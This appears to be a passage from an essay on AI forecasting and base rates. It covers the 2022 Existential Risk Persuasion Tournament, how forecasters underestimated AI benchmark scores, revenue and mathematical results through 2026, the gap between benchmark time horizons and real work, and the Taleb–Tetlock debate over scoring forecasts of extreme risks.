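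A forecaster could find more cases by studying individual technologies instead of the whole economy. AI Impacts searched dozens of technological trends for sudden jumps, and in 2020 it reported ten that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One came with the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. These cases show that such jumps happen, but they don't give a base rate for technologies in general, because the researchers looked partly where they suspected jumps.

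A technology can jump ahead, however, without economic growth speeding up. Halperin points out in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the web. Sudden progress in AI therefore has many more precedents than a sudden acceleration of the economy, and evidence of such progress should move a growth forecast only partway toward such an acceleration.

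Halperin asks whether forecasters should anchor to those 150 years or to the much longer history in which growth sped up. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that these starting beliefs, more than beliefs about AI itself, may explain why the two groups remain so far apart even when they have an incentive to agree. Forecasters can also combine the two histories. Someone who gives 90% weight to steady growth and 10% to Roodman's model should put the chance of 30% growth by 2043 at about 5%, because the chance is about even under Roodman's model and almost zero under steady growth. With 2% weight on Roodman's model, the chance falls to 1%. Two or three revolutions are too few to settle which weight is right, so the forecast has to rest mostly on evidence about what AI can do and how quickly the economy can use it.

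## How forecasters who rely on base rates have done on AI

Forecasters have published probabilities about AI for several years, and enough of those questions have resolved to check how well base rates worked. Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, revenue and results in mathematics. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where AI has changed little so far.

### The 2022 tournament

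Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in various fields. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

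Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| a catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
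| a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad one would be. The superforecasters' figures for 2100 imply that an AI catastrophe has an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and the experts' figures imply 25%. Extinction is about ten times the size of the smallest catastrophe, so these probabilities correspond to tail exponents of about 0.75 and 0.6, close to the estimates for wars. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war, 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, imply a much thinner tail, with an exponent of about 1.7. These exponents are rough because they are calculated from the medians of separate questions.

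The participants' written reasons about AI relied less on base rates than one might expect, and were mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. One team did judge extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Participants had more data on pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, centuries of data on natural plagues imply about a 20% chance of a major one by 2100, which forecasters could adjust for modern medicine.

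Several teams used the record of earlier AI forecasts as another base rate. Some correctly pointed out that bold predictions of AGI, such as Ray Kurzweil's, had not come true. Another team noted, also correctly, that progress on specific tasks had often outpaced expert predictions, which suggests the opposite conclusion about how fast AI will advance.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants.

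### Scoring the near-term questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
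| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same improvement in language models, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

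Across all the scored questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and base rates work well on such questions. But assuming no change was bound to fail on the AI tests, because scores were rising quickly.

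The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Better forecasts of AI progress would not have removed the disagreement either. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

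Waiting until 2100 won't settle whose forecast was better either. If humanity survives AI until then, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

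| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
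| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Task length here is METR's time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a task by how long it would take a person.

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most others on the panel but still far too low. Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd had not appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

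The timing of the scoring somewhat exaggerates the pattern. Several of these forecasts were for the end of 2026, and by October only those that were too low could already have been proved wrong. Lehmann found the same bias on Metaculus. The bias cannot explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, and the forecasts for the end of 2025 were also too low. One of Todd's own forecasts, a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may still turn out to be too high.

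The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, reasoning that answering hard questions with known answers was a long way from having new ideas.

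### Forecasts that held

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Their forecasts followed the usual base rate, since large economies seldom change course within two years. The forecasters deserve credit for accuracy, but these forecasts were among the easiest to make.

Some forecasts of test scores were good too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people from around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the year-end score on FrontierMath, a math test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research, slightly too high on one programming test and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half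 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who gave later dates were about as accurate on the tests.

The same group forecast AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology less accurately than it forecast test scores. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

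### Test scores and real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Researchers can estimate METR's time horizon for a new model from its scores on other tests. For the best models in September 2026, this gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam compares that figure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The central estimates of the time horizon inside the two companies are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the test-based figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

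Naam also tested *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The task lengths it predicted were more than 110 times those inside either company. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Both can be right, since Todd relied largely on tests and revenue and Naam on everyday research work.

Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messier work. Tests are therefore a biased sample of tasks, and a trend fitted to their results belongs to a different reference class from AI's progress on work inside a company.

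Some of the gap may come from the way analysts calculate a time horizon. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. Suppose that AI's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long. If 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, AI must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% time horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% are impossible, AI has no 80% horizon.

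Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress, but the company removed the most compelling evidence from the published report. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that task lengths from tests do not carry over to ordinary work, but weaker evidence about how fast the most advanced company is moving. It may also partly explain why AI can solve famous problems with little effect on GDP.

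### A frequency that stopped applying

Open problems in mathematics once had a usable base rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked them by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. The most solved in a single year had been four, but 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved in November.

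The rate rose from less than one problem a year to the equivalent of 64. If solutions had kept arriving independently at the old rate, the chance of 32 in six months would have been less than 1 in 10^46. Even at the record pace of four a year, the chance would have been less than 1 in 10^26.

The new rate is not a safe base rate either. At 64 a year, the problems left in the top 100 would last a year at most, and they may be harder than those already solved. A count of solved problems also leaves out the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number of problems attempted for one set of results. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, about 9%. The model had completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. An earlier announcement had put the success rate at 45%, so even the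 new rate depends heavily on which problems and results are counted.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecaster who misses badly may have used the wrong reference class, given extreme outcomes too little weight, or relied on a process that has since changed. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

Much of the error on test scores and revenue came from using the wrong reference class when a better one was available. Forecasters who extended recent AI trends came close on FrontierMath in 2025, and extending OpenAI's past growth predicted its 2026 revenue far better than the record of large companies did. Naam's comparison shows the opposite mistake of applying a trend in test scores to work that differs from the tests.

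It is harder to show that the forecasters gave extreme outcomes too little probability. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, but even well-calibrated forecasters should see about one in every 43 such events happen. Four surprises on AI are stronger evidence, though they share a cause and so count for less than four independent ones. The participants erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, which hints that their ranges were too narrow in general and that they had no special bias against AI.

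A forecaster who saw only the yearly counts for mathematics might conclude that they had always had a heavy tail, not that the process had changed. Suppose the counts had a power law tail with an α of 1.5. After 34 years of data, the next year would have a 1 in 35 chance of setting a record and, if it did, a 1 in 23 chance of reaching at least eight times the old one. The overall chance is about 1 in 800, which is small but far higher than the 1 in 10^26 that a thin tail gives. The evidence that the process changed is that people solved the earlier problems and AI solved most of the recent ones. Assuming a heavier tail would have made the forecast less wrong, but it would not have shown when the change was coming. The Olympiad medal and the FrontierMath scores gave some warning of that.

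### What a yes-or-no tournament can test

These track records mostly cover forecasts of test scores, dates and yes-or-no events. Taleb and colleagues had already criticized the use of such records to judge extreme risks, calling it the "superforecasting" masquerade. They argue that probabilities are easy to score because they lie between 0 and 1, while the losses that matter have no such limit.

Small errors in a probability can become large errors in the size of a loss, and Taleb and colleagues show in a later reply that the errors in size can be unlimited. If losses start at L and follow a power law with tail exponent α, they exceed the size L · P^(−1/α) with probability P. When a forecaster knows nothing about P and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average of this size is infinite if α is 1 or less.

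That result depends on the forecaster knowing almost nothing. If the forecaster starts from the same assumption and then sees the event happen once, in any number of trials, the average is finite for any α above 0.5, a range that includes the estimates for wars. Information about probabilities therefore reduces uncertainty about sizes, as long as the forecaster can estimate α in some other way.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that the two programmes serve different purposes. Better forecasters can give fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings, and policymakers can then decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of all real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. The advantage is large when threats are common. If only 1 case in 100 is a real threat, superforecasters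 still raise about 32 false alarms for every correct warning, compared with about 61 for ordinary forecasters. These figures hold only if superforecasters' skill carries over to rare events, which Tetlock and colleagues say nobody had tested.

They also suggest scoring rules that penalize overconfidence about rare events more heavily. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. The Brier score, which squares the error, gives penalties of 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost the same. A logarithmic score gives 4.6 and 9.2. But under any scoring rule, some of the rare events have to happen before the scores can show who was right, and forecasters can't wait for several AI catastrophes.

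Their strongest point is still that choosing which risks to prepare for requires judging how likely they are. Taleb and colleagues accept that some alarms are frivolous and would limit precaution to risks that multiply and spread, as pandemics do. But someone still has to judge whether a new technology, such as genetically modified crops, poses such a risk.

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose views on extinction to trust, which supports Taleb's side on one practical point. But Taleb and colleagues prefer to estimate the tail exponent from past cases, and this works only while the process that produced those cases continues. An exponent fitted to accidents from before AI agents were widely used could go out of date as quickly as the old rate of progress in mathematics did.
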